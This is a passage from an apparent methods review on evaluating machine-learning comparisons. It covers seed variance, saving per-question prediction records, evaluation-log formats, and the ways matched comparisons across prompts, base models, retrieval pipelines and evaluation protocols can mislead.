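Other studies found less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents train a small model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. The variation measured with one training recipe is therefore a poor guide to the variation with another.

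*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) shows how to separate chance variation in training from chance variation in testing. It compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs and tested one of the resulting models twice. The runs' average scores differed by about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another, and most of the variation on individual benchmarks seemed to come from testing. The full recipe's gain of about 18 points over the base model is far too large for either source of variation to explain.

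When effects are smaller, a single run can give a wrong answer that is still statistically significant. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. Under the accuracy reward, the three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was significant when tested separately, although the sign changed with the seed.

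Researchers rarely measure how much results vary between training runs of large models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to examine 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only 4 mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. An obvious reason is that repeating a full pretraining run doubles the cost. Türkoğlu suggests that reports should at least state when a result comes from a single run.

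The checkpoints saved during a single training run may give an estimate of the variation between seeds without training more models. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoints can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks. They are less useful for judging a particular gain, because checkpoints from one run can't show that another seed would have gone badly wrong, as one did for the Greek model.

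Fine-tuning often requires so little compute that researchers can repeat it. The analysis should then treat each training run as one observation, however many questions the test has. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's accuracy findings held up under this kind of analysis. They compared 15 separately trained models, some of which had a second phase of training that mixed answers without reasoning into the reasoning data. The models with and without this phase differed by 6.9 points in accuracy. Randomly reassigning the models to the two groups would produce a difference that large with a probability of only 0.0008.

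## What records let someone else check the comparison?

Readers can check a comparison using prediction records. Each record saves the input, raw output, settings and score for one method's answer to one question. With these records, a reader can run a paired test, which needs each method's result on every question. They can also see whether a length limit cut off some responses or the scorer misread them. A published average doesn't contain enough information for these checks.

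### What to save for each question

This made-up record is for the question about the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*:

| Field | Entry | Mistake that would stay hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question identifier and dataset version | q-0417, version 1.2, text hash 7d1e | The methods answered different questions |
| Rendered prompt | The exact text the model received, including template and documents | One prompt lacked the chat template |
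| Retrieved passages, in order | w-8812, w-0093, w-5120 | One method got the same passages in a better order |
| Model revision | Qwen3-8B, revision 9c2f | The model changed between the two runs |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, seed 7, limit 4,096 tokens | The methods ran at different temperatures |
| Software versions | Inference program 2.4, harness 81b3 | An upgrade changed a default setting |
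| Raw output | "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. She came from Somers Town, London." | The software deleted text before scoring |
| Stop reason | The model ended the response | The response ran into the length limit |
| Extracted answer | "Somers Town, London" | The scorer picked the wrong part of the response |
| Scorer version | Exact match, version 3 | The two methods had different scoring rules |
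| Score | 0 (reference: "London") | Someone miscalculated the average |
| Tokens | 1,212 in, 17 out | One method used far more computation |
| Errors | One timeout, then a normal response | Failed calls counted as wrong answers, or disappeared |

Settings and software versions usually stay the same throughout a run, so a team can save them once and link each record to them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test, and keeping the judge's logs if an LLM judge does the scoring.

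The first field includes a hash, a short code computed from the text, because an identifier can stay the same when the question changes. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found this when they reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation harness. One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The published results and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same 1,000 identifiers, but not one question was the same. HELM draws the questions from a table using a fixed random seed, and a newer version of a data-processing library had put the table's rows in a different order. Anyone who matched the results by identifier would have compared answers to different questions.

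The recorded raw output has to be the text before any trimming. Pythia-6.9B's published answers on a reasoning benchmark were empty and scored zero. The model had written something each time, but HELM treated the line break at the start of each response as the signal to stop and cut the whole response. In the rerun, the answers were not empty and scored low but above zero. The converted records showed the empty answers, but Batzner and colleagues needed lower-level files from the original run to find the cause.

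### What other people can do with the records

Anyone with both methods' records can apply a new scorer to all the saved responses without rerunning the models, and can recalculate the averages. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that the average over all questions differs by several points from the average of the 57 subject scores. Papers often don't state which average they used, but per-question scores are enough to calculate both.

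Readers can also use the per-question scores to repeat the paired test, and the stop reasons to count how many of each method's responses reached the length limit.

Failed calls need a separate check. Suppose the old method answers 290 of 500 questions correctly, or 58.0%. The new method's calls fail on 20 questions, and it gets 288 of the other 480 right. If the harness drops the failures, the new method scores 60.0% and leads by 2 points. If it counts them as wrong answers, the new method scores 57.6% and trails. The records show which 20 questions the new method did not answer, so the team can repeat those calls or compare the methods on the 480 questions that both answered.

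Records from many models can also expose a flaw in the benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined a task meant to test deduction, with questions such as which animal a wolf called Emily is afraid of. Grouping the questions by which models tended to get them right produced three groups, which matched the animal in the correct answer almost exactly. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name. A training method that only shifted this tendency could raise the score without improving deduction.

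### Answering each question back to back

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, built their records into the experiment. They compared two ways for an assistant to remember long conversations. Their own system has a language model turn each message into short facts and searches those, while the baseline searches the original transcript. Both answered the same 1,985 LoCoMo questions as follows:

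1. The harness opens the memory store in read-only mode.
2. The memory system retrieves facts for a question, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes an answer from them.
3. The baseline immediately retrieves transcript passages for the same question, and the same model writes an answer from those.
4. The harness saves both answers in one row, along with the amount of retrieved text and the response time for each system.
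5. An LLM judge from another model family marks both answers in the same session, without labels showing which system wrote which.

Read-only mode is necessary because searching this memory changes it. Each fact has a weight that falls as the conversation continues and returns to 1 whenever a search retrieves the fact. Without read-only mode, question 900 would use a store that 899 earlier searches had altered, and a second run would start from a different store than the first. The harness discards these updates, so the store is identical before and after the test. The same problem can arise with any system that keeps notes, files or conversation history between questions. Read-only mode also means that the experiment tests a frozen memory, whereas the memory would keep changing in normal use.

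The two systems were both right or both wrong on 1,473 questions. Of the other 512, the memory system alone was right on 276 and the baseline alone on 236, a lead of 2.0 points that could be chance (p = 0.085). Earlier studies usually leave out one of the benchmark's five categories. Without it, the memory system leads by 6.8 points, which is far too much to be chance, but on the omitted category it trails by 14.6. Since the published rows cover all five categories, readers can calculate the lead with or without that one.

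Running the systems back to back also corrected an earlier claim, based on two separate runs, that the memory system was several times slower than the baseline. In the paired run, the median response times were almost equal, at 1.74 and 1.77 seconds, so the earlier gap came mostly from how busy the provider was on different days. When Edogun and colleagues repeated an accuracy comparison a week later, the result differed by 4 points, twice the memory system's overall lead.

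The harness always ran the memory system first. Alternating the order would make the protocol a little stricter by ruling out any advantage from going first or second. According to the paper, each row contains the predictions, whether they were correct, the amount of retrieved text and the response times. Someone else could use these records to recompute the tests or rescore the answers, but would also need the retrieved text to find out whether a wrong answer came from a bad search.

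In the saved answers for the omitted category, the rate depended heavily on the rule for recognising when a system had declined to answer, with one rule giving 3.6% and another 16.6%. Rerunning the model couldn't settle which rule is better, because the hosted model's answers vary even at temperature 0. Edogun and colleagues therefore treat the saved predictions as the official record of the experiment.

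### What current tools and formats save

The lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval, is a free program that runs many benchmarks on many models. Its developers, Biderman and colleagues, found that small details of a benchmark often get lost when other teams rewrite its code. For example, nearly all questions in ARC have four options, but one has five, and three of HumanEval's 164 problems lack the example tests that the rest have. They recommend publishing the exact evaluation code and prompts. Researchers who use lm-eval can do much of this by naming the task and the lm-eval version. The program can also save every response and score, but only if the user turns on sample logging.

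*EvalCards* and *Evaluation Cards* have similar names but different purposes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model that lists its benchmarks, metrics, scores and prompting. Filling in a card exposes gaps in public reporting. In the paper's example for Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric is missing for 6 of the 11 capability benchmarks. A card has no per-question results, so readers can't run a paired test from two cards.

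*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that collects published scores and flags missing information. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. These figures cover only what the database contains, so some of the missing settings may be in a paper or blog post that the collection process did not capture. Where the developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developer's entry contained none of the basic settings, and the outside group's contained 16.6% of them on average.

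The most developed shared format for full records is Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026. It has one file for the run and an optional second file that lists each question's input, raw output, extracted answer, score, tokens and errors. Converters produce these files from the logs of lm-eval, HELM and Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show the scores on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record.

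By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results, but many were only overall scores from papers and leaderboards. Only 23% of results include the temperature when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. The format also has no main field for retrieved passages, so a retrieval experiment has to store them in the general metadata or the message history.

If the original log has no numeric score for a question, the lm-eval converter enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong. This could make a technical failure look like a mistake by the model, so it is safer to publish the original logs as well.

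OpenEval, the collection behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, is organised by question instead of by run. It holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models and stores each original question separately from the prompt the model received.

Official guidance is recent. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments on a draft and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The NAAIMES guide, which builds on that draft, recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. It does not specify which recommendations a team with little money should put first.

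### What records can't preserve or reveal

When a provider retires a hosted model, people can still rescore the model's saved answers, but nobody can run it on new questions or confirm that it produced those answers. A comparison is easier to extend later if it includes at least one open-weight model and records that model's exact revision.

Some hosted models don't return their full reasoning. The record can then include the number of reasoning tokens, if the provider reports it, but not the full text. A reader can see from the count that one method used more reasoning tokens than another but can't check what the extra reasoning contained.

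Copyright can prevent a team from publishing the retrieved passages, and therefore the rendered prompt. The team can instead publish the prompt template, the passage identifiers, the points where it cut off each passage, and a hash of the finished prompt. Someone with access to the same collection can rebuild the prompt and use the hash to confirm that it is identical. This doesn't work for web pages that have since changed, unless someone kept a copy.

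Published questions and answers can also end up in the training data of later models, which would inflate those models' scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that publication helps developers find benchmark questions and filter them out. This helps only when developers choose to filter. The paper also accepts safeguards such as keeping some questions private, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication for a fixed period.

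A team that has to keep its questions secret can still publish both methods' scores under anonymous question numbers. Other people can then repeat the paired test and look for missing answers, but they have to trust the team's scoring.

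## When does a matched comparison mislead?

Holding the pipeline fixed removes confounders, but the pipeline may still favor one method, and the result may not hold in a different pipeline. Matching the pipeline can also hold constant the thing that a method improves.

### A shared prompt that held one model back

A matched comparison can mislead when the shared prompt lowers only one model's score. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* compared six models using HELM's standard prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. On MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%, a 13-point lead for o3 Mini. When the prompt asked both models to reason step by step, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%, which is a tie because the 95% intervals extend about 3 points either way. o3 Mini reasons before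 answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, so the standard prompt had lowered only Claude's score.

A comparison can also mislead when every method uses the same learning rate. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA on GSM8K by 64.06 to 52.82 at a rate of 0.000001, because LoRA-GA's starting gradients are about 100 times larger. With each method at its best rate from the whole range tested, plain LoRA scored higher than most of the variants.

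Tuning each method separately avoids this problem, but the results then depend partly on luck in the tuning. *Optimization before Evaluation*, for example, ran the prompt optimiser only once for each model and dataset, so chance in those searches may explain part of the change in model rankings it reports.

### Two checkpoints, one training signal

A result can also depend on a part of the pipeline that nobody varied, such as the base model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. They compared two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and the other after training on 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text. Both then learned from the same saved responses with the same random rewards, with 16 runs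 for each combination. Scores are percentages on synthetic arithmetic problems.

| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses. Its higher starting score can't fully explain this, because another pair of OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5%, and their best runs reached 8.5% and 55% after identical training with correct rewards. Two base models with the same size, design and score can therefore respond very differently to a training method.

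Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to test questions that had leaked into Qwen's training data, and finds that much of one Qwen model's apparent gain came from adapting to the chat template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests leaked data as a cause, because rewards for wrong answers improved Qwen3-8B considerably but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. Leaked questions can't fully explain the gains Mao and colleagues found, because their arithmetic problems were newly generated. Whatever the cause, two teams could run careful matched comparisons and reach opposite conclusions if one tested only Qwen and the other only Llama.

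### A ranking that depends on where citations are counted

The document collection can matter just as much. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) kept five retrieval pipelines fixed and varied the embedding model, the collection and the judge. One collection has 1,132 requirements in the style of aircraft software certification, with links showing which requirement derives from which. The other has Wikipedia paragraphs from MuSiQue. The graph pipeline starts from ordinary search results and follows the links.

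This table gives citation F1, which compares the items an answer cites with the items annotated as correct. Each cell shows plain retrieval first, then graph retrieval. The columns group questions by how many linked items they require.

| Collection and embedding model | Short chains | Medium chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, small model | 0.757 / 0.751 | 0.712 / 0.720 | 0.089 / 0.172 |
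| Aerospace, larger model | 0.756 / 0.745 | 0.689 / 0.707 | 0.195 / 0.253 |
| Wikipedia, larger model | 0.742 / 0.841 | 0.415 / 0.632 | 0.277 / 0.463 |

The pattern held with a different embedding model, but on a different collection two near-ties became clear wins for graph retrieval. The links in the Wikipedia graph joined only correct passages, which might have revealed the answer. Akarsu and colleagues therefore added links between irrelevant passages, and graph retrieval still won by 0.08 to 0.16.

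They also found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the items retrieved or the items cited in the answers. On the aerospace questions with the small embedding model, the graph pipeline gave the language model about 15 items per question, of which 12% were correct. The answers cited only about 5 items, of which 48% were correct. Graph retrieval ranks last on the precision of its retrieved items but first or tied for first on the precision of its citations.

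A companion paper shows how easily this can happen. Akarsu and Özdemir (2026), in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, report that graph retrieval "cites" 14.9 items per answer with a precision of 0.120. The other paper gives exactly those figures for the retrieved items, so the companion paper seems to have counted everything retrieved as a citation. These are the two papers' F1 scores for medium chains with the small embedding model:

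| Pipeline | Companion paper | Citations in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.548 | 0.712 |
| Adaptive | 0.410 | 0.499 |
| Agent with graph search | 0.398 | 0.415 |
| Agent | 0.396 | 0.414 |
| Graph retrieval | 0.308 | 0.720 |

Someone who reads the answers and checks their sources needs the right-hand column. The precision of the retrieved items matters more to someone who pays for the input tokens. The papers also give different origins for the aerospace collection. One describes it as text that GPT-5.4 generated from a hand-written outline, and the other as confidential documents that GPT-5.4 anonymised, so it is unclear how far the results apply to real requirements.

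A matched comparison of faithfulness can become out of date when a language model is the judge, because the model's verdicts can change. In a study by Akarsu and colleagues, the judge was less stable than the pipelines. They had GPT-5.4 decide whether 300 answers were faithful to the retrieved text. When it judged the same inputs again on the same day, 88% of its verdicts were unchanged. Eleven weeks later, only 56% were unchanged, and the figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%, no better than chance.

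### Matching away the effect

Over-matching means holding fixed something that a method changes to improve its answers. In this experiment, plain retrieval sent the language model five passages, while graph retrieval sent up to 15. Graph retrieval does better by following links to correct items that plain search misses. Its answers cited 68–74% of the correct items, compared with 46–65% for plain retrieval. Limiting both methods to five passages would discard most of what following the links adds. Giving plain retrieval 15 passages is a better control, because it tests whether more ordinary search results would do just as well. Akarsu and colleagues did not run this control, but Han and colleagues' token-matched test suggests that the gap would shrink.

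Answer length raises the same problem for MARO, a five-agent system that Khoeurn and colleagues compared with plain retrieval on 100 questions, 90 of them answerable. Graders scored completeness from 0 to 2 by how many of a question's required points the answer covered. MARO scored 0.226 higher than plain retrieval (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344), and two simplified versions of MARO had similar gains. One of the simplified versions generated about 610 tokens per recorded model call, compared with about 170 for plain retrieval.

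Limiting every system to 170 tokens would probably remove much of the gain, since covering more points takes more words. Length confounds a comparison when the judge favors longer answers regardless of content, but these graders checked answers against a list of points and gave no credit for length. Here the extra length is part of how the systems produce more complete answers. A fairer control would be to prompt plain retrieval for a fuller answer and count how many more points it covers.

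That control is especially important here because plain retrieval's prompt included a strict one-sentence instruction to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. In each run, it refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions, and in about half of those cases it had retrieved some of the evidence. If those refusals scored zero for completeness, plain retrieval averaged about 1.69 on the questions it did answer, compared with MARO's 1.57 on all 90. MARO may have scored higher than 1.57 on the questions that plain retrieval answered, so these averages don't rule out a real gain. But the refusal instruction could account for much of the measured difference.

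### Parts that can't be swapped one at a time

A matched comparison of one component assumes that the rest of the system stays the same when that component changes. In MARO, changing one component often changes what the others do. The planner can split a question into several searches, each search produces a draft answer, and the selector chooses among the drafts. Without the planner there is only one search and one draft, so the selector has nothing to do. This matches the recorded calls, which fell from 345 per 100 questions in the full system to 200 without the planner, exactly enough to write and check each answer once. Comparing the two versions therefore tests the planner, the selector and the extra searches together.

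Changing the language model has similar side effects. When Khoeurn and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with EXAONE 4.0 32B, plain retrieval found the same passages, but MARO's new planner model wrote different searches. The share of annotated evidence in the first 3,000 characters MARO retrieved fell from 0.517 to 0.496. Giving both models the same saved searches would isolate the writing stage, but neither system would then run as designed. When parts depend on each other this much, it is often better to compare whole systems and credit the result to the whole system.

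### The same answers under 24 protocols

Khoeurn and colleagues saved every answer and then tested how much the verdict on MARO depended on the evaluation protocol. Each protocol specifies which runs count (one of three, or their average), which questions count (all 100 or the 90 answerable ones), which model wrote the answers and what the judge saw. They judged the Qwen answers both with and without each system's sources and intermediate steps, and the EXAONE answers only with them. Four choices of runs, two sets of questions and three combinations of model and judge input give 24 protocols for correctness.

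The table shows MARO's correctness score minus plain retrieval's, on the same scale from 0 to 2. The first three rows are averages over three runs. The human reviewers graded only the first run and did not know which system wrote which answer.

| Model that wrote the answers | Grader | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | LLM judge with the full record | +0.060 | −0.080 to +0.200 |
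| Qwen | LLM judge without the record | −0.010 | −0.157 to +0.130 |
| EXAONE | LLM judge with the full record | −0.118 | −0.283 to +0.047 |
| Qwen | Human reviewers | +0.117 | −0.023 to +0.258 |

The sign of the difference changes, but every interval includes zero and all the intervals overlap. The results are therefore weak evidence that changing the model or the judge's input reverses the ranking. They are just as consistent with the two systems being about equally correct.

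A matched comparison can mislead when it reports only one protocol. In the protocol that used Qwen, the full record, the first run and only the answerable questions, MARO led plain retrieval by 0.233. Across all 24 protocols, the difference ranged from −0.121 to +0.233, and its interval was above zero in four. Those four excluded the unanswerable questions, on which plain retrieval earned credit for refusing while MARO usually offered related information instead. MARO's lead in completeness varied much less, from 0.167 to 0.311, and the interval was above zero in all 12 protocols. The human reviewers found a lead of 0.367.

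To isolate the effect of the checking stage's report, Khoeurn and colleagues graded MARO's first-run answers again without the report, leaving the answers unchanged. The judge gave the same correctness score to 95 of the 100 answers, and the other five all scored higher with the report. If random variation alone had caused the five changes, they would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. The study didn't measure how often the judge's score changes on identical input, so the effect of the report is plausible but unproven.

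### What factorial designs and extra models cost

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen options, extending the two-by-two example to more parts and options. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), for instance, combines plain and graph retrieval with two kinds of search agent, one that follows prompts and one trained by reinforcement learning. Such a design can show whether the better retriever depends on the agent.

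Each part of the pipeline that a comparison varies multiplies the number of runs. Akarsu and colleagues ran 5 pipelines on 296 aerospace questions 3 times, for 4,440 runs, and then repeated them all with the other embedding model. On Wikipedia they ran only 3 pipelines on 200 questions, once, with one embedding model. This took 600 runs, where a full design would have needed 6,000, but the results can't show whether the embedding model matters on Wikipedia.

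Ten parts with two options each would give 1,024 combinations. A fractional design runs only a chosen subset, which makes some interactions impossible to tell apart from other effects. Researchers can limit this problem by varying the parts most likely to interact with the method, such as the tool-call format for search agents or the collection size for retrievers.

Repeating a training experiment on several base models requires a new set of runs for each. Mao and colleagues needed 64 short runs for just two checkpoints and two sets of responses. If the budget covers only two or three models, they should come from different families with different training data, since three sizes of Qwen may share whatever makes a method work on Qwen. Agreement among three models is still weak evidence about a fourth with a very different training history.

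### Multiverse analysis, and whether it leaves a verdict

Khoeurn and colleagues' 24 protocols form a small multiverse analysis. Steegen and colleagues proposed this approach in 2016 to show how much a result depends on reasonable choices in data processing. The analyst repeats the analysis under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve shows these results from lowest to highest, along with the choices behind each one.

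With saved answers, changing which runs or questions count requires only arithmetic, while changing the judge's input took 600 new judgments and changing the model took 600 new answers. But the number of combinations of choices grows quickly. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) has 960 in one reanalysis that includes language models. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 for one question about immigration and welfare. Agents save the labour of listing the options by hand, but those with opposing views favoured different choices, so the spread of results still depends on who lists the options.

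With enough variants, almost any result will fail in some of them, and critics object that this makes it impossible to draw a conclusion. *IPMAN* (2026) discusses an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations whose results have been taken to show that political science lacks robustness. It distinguishes between looking at the range of estimates and looking at which choices produce which estimates. The range alone is a poor guide, because one bad option can widen it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) takes the second, more useful approach and marks the three choices that most often overturn each result, so readers can debate those choices instead of the range.

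Many choices also don't matter for the comparison. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, separate choices that shift every system's score equally from those that shift some scores more than others. Only the second kind can change a ranking. They measured how well speech models capture the acoustic arrangement of vowels, and pretrained models scored 0.0545 higher than simpler acoustic features. Changing which vowels they compared changed this gap by 0.146 on average, while changing the number of vowels changed it by only 0.005. Even so, the ranking of models stayed the same under the choices they tested, although the ranking of languages changed.

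The share of protocols that favour a method is not the probability that the method is better. Four of Khoeurn and colleagues' 24 protocols favoured MARO on correctness, but the protocols reuse the same questions and many of the same answers, and adding a few similar protocols would change the share. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes more formal ways to reach a verdict, including weighted averages of the results and tests that account for the number of combinations. With a weighted average, someone still has to decide how much each protocol should count.

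Khoeurn and colleagues call a result robust only if every protocol gives a clear difference in the same direction. This rule gets stricter with each protocol added. Single runs are noisier than averages, so a small but real difference can fail the rule for lack of data. MARO's correctness lead was clear in only one of the six protocols that average all three runs, so noise in single runs isn't the only reason the lead failed. The rule is most convincing when researchers choose the protocols before seeing any scores, but Khoeurn and colleagues added the grading without the record after seeing identical answers receive different grades.
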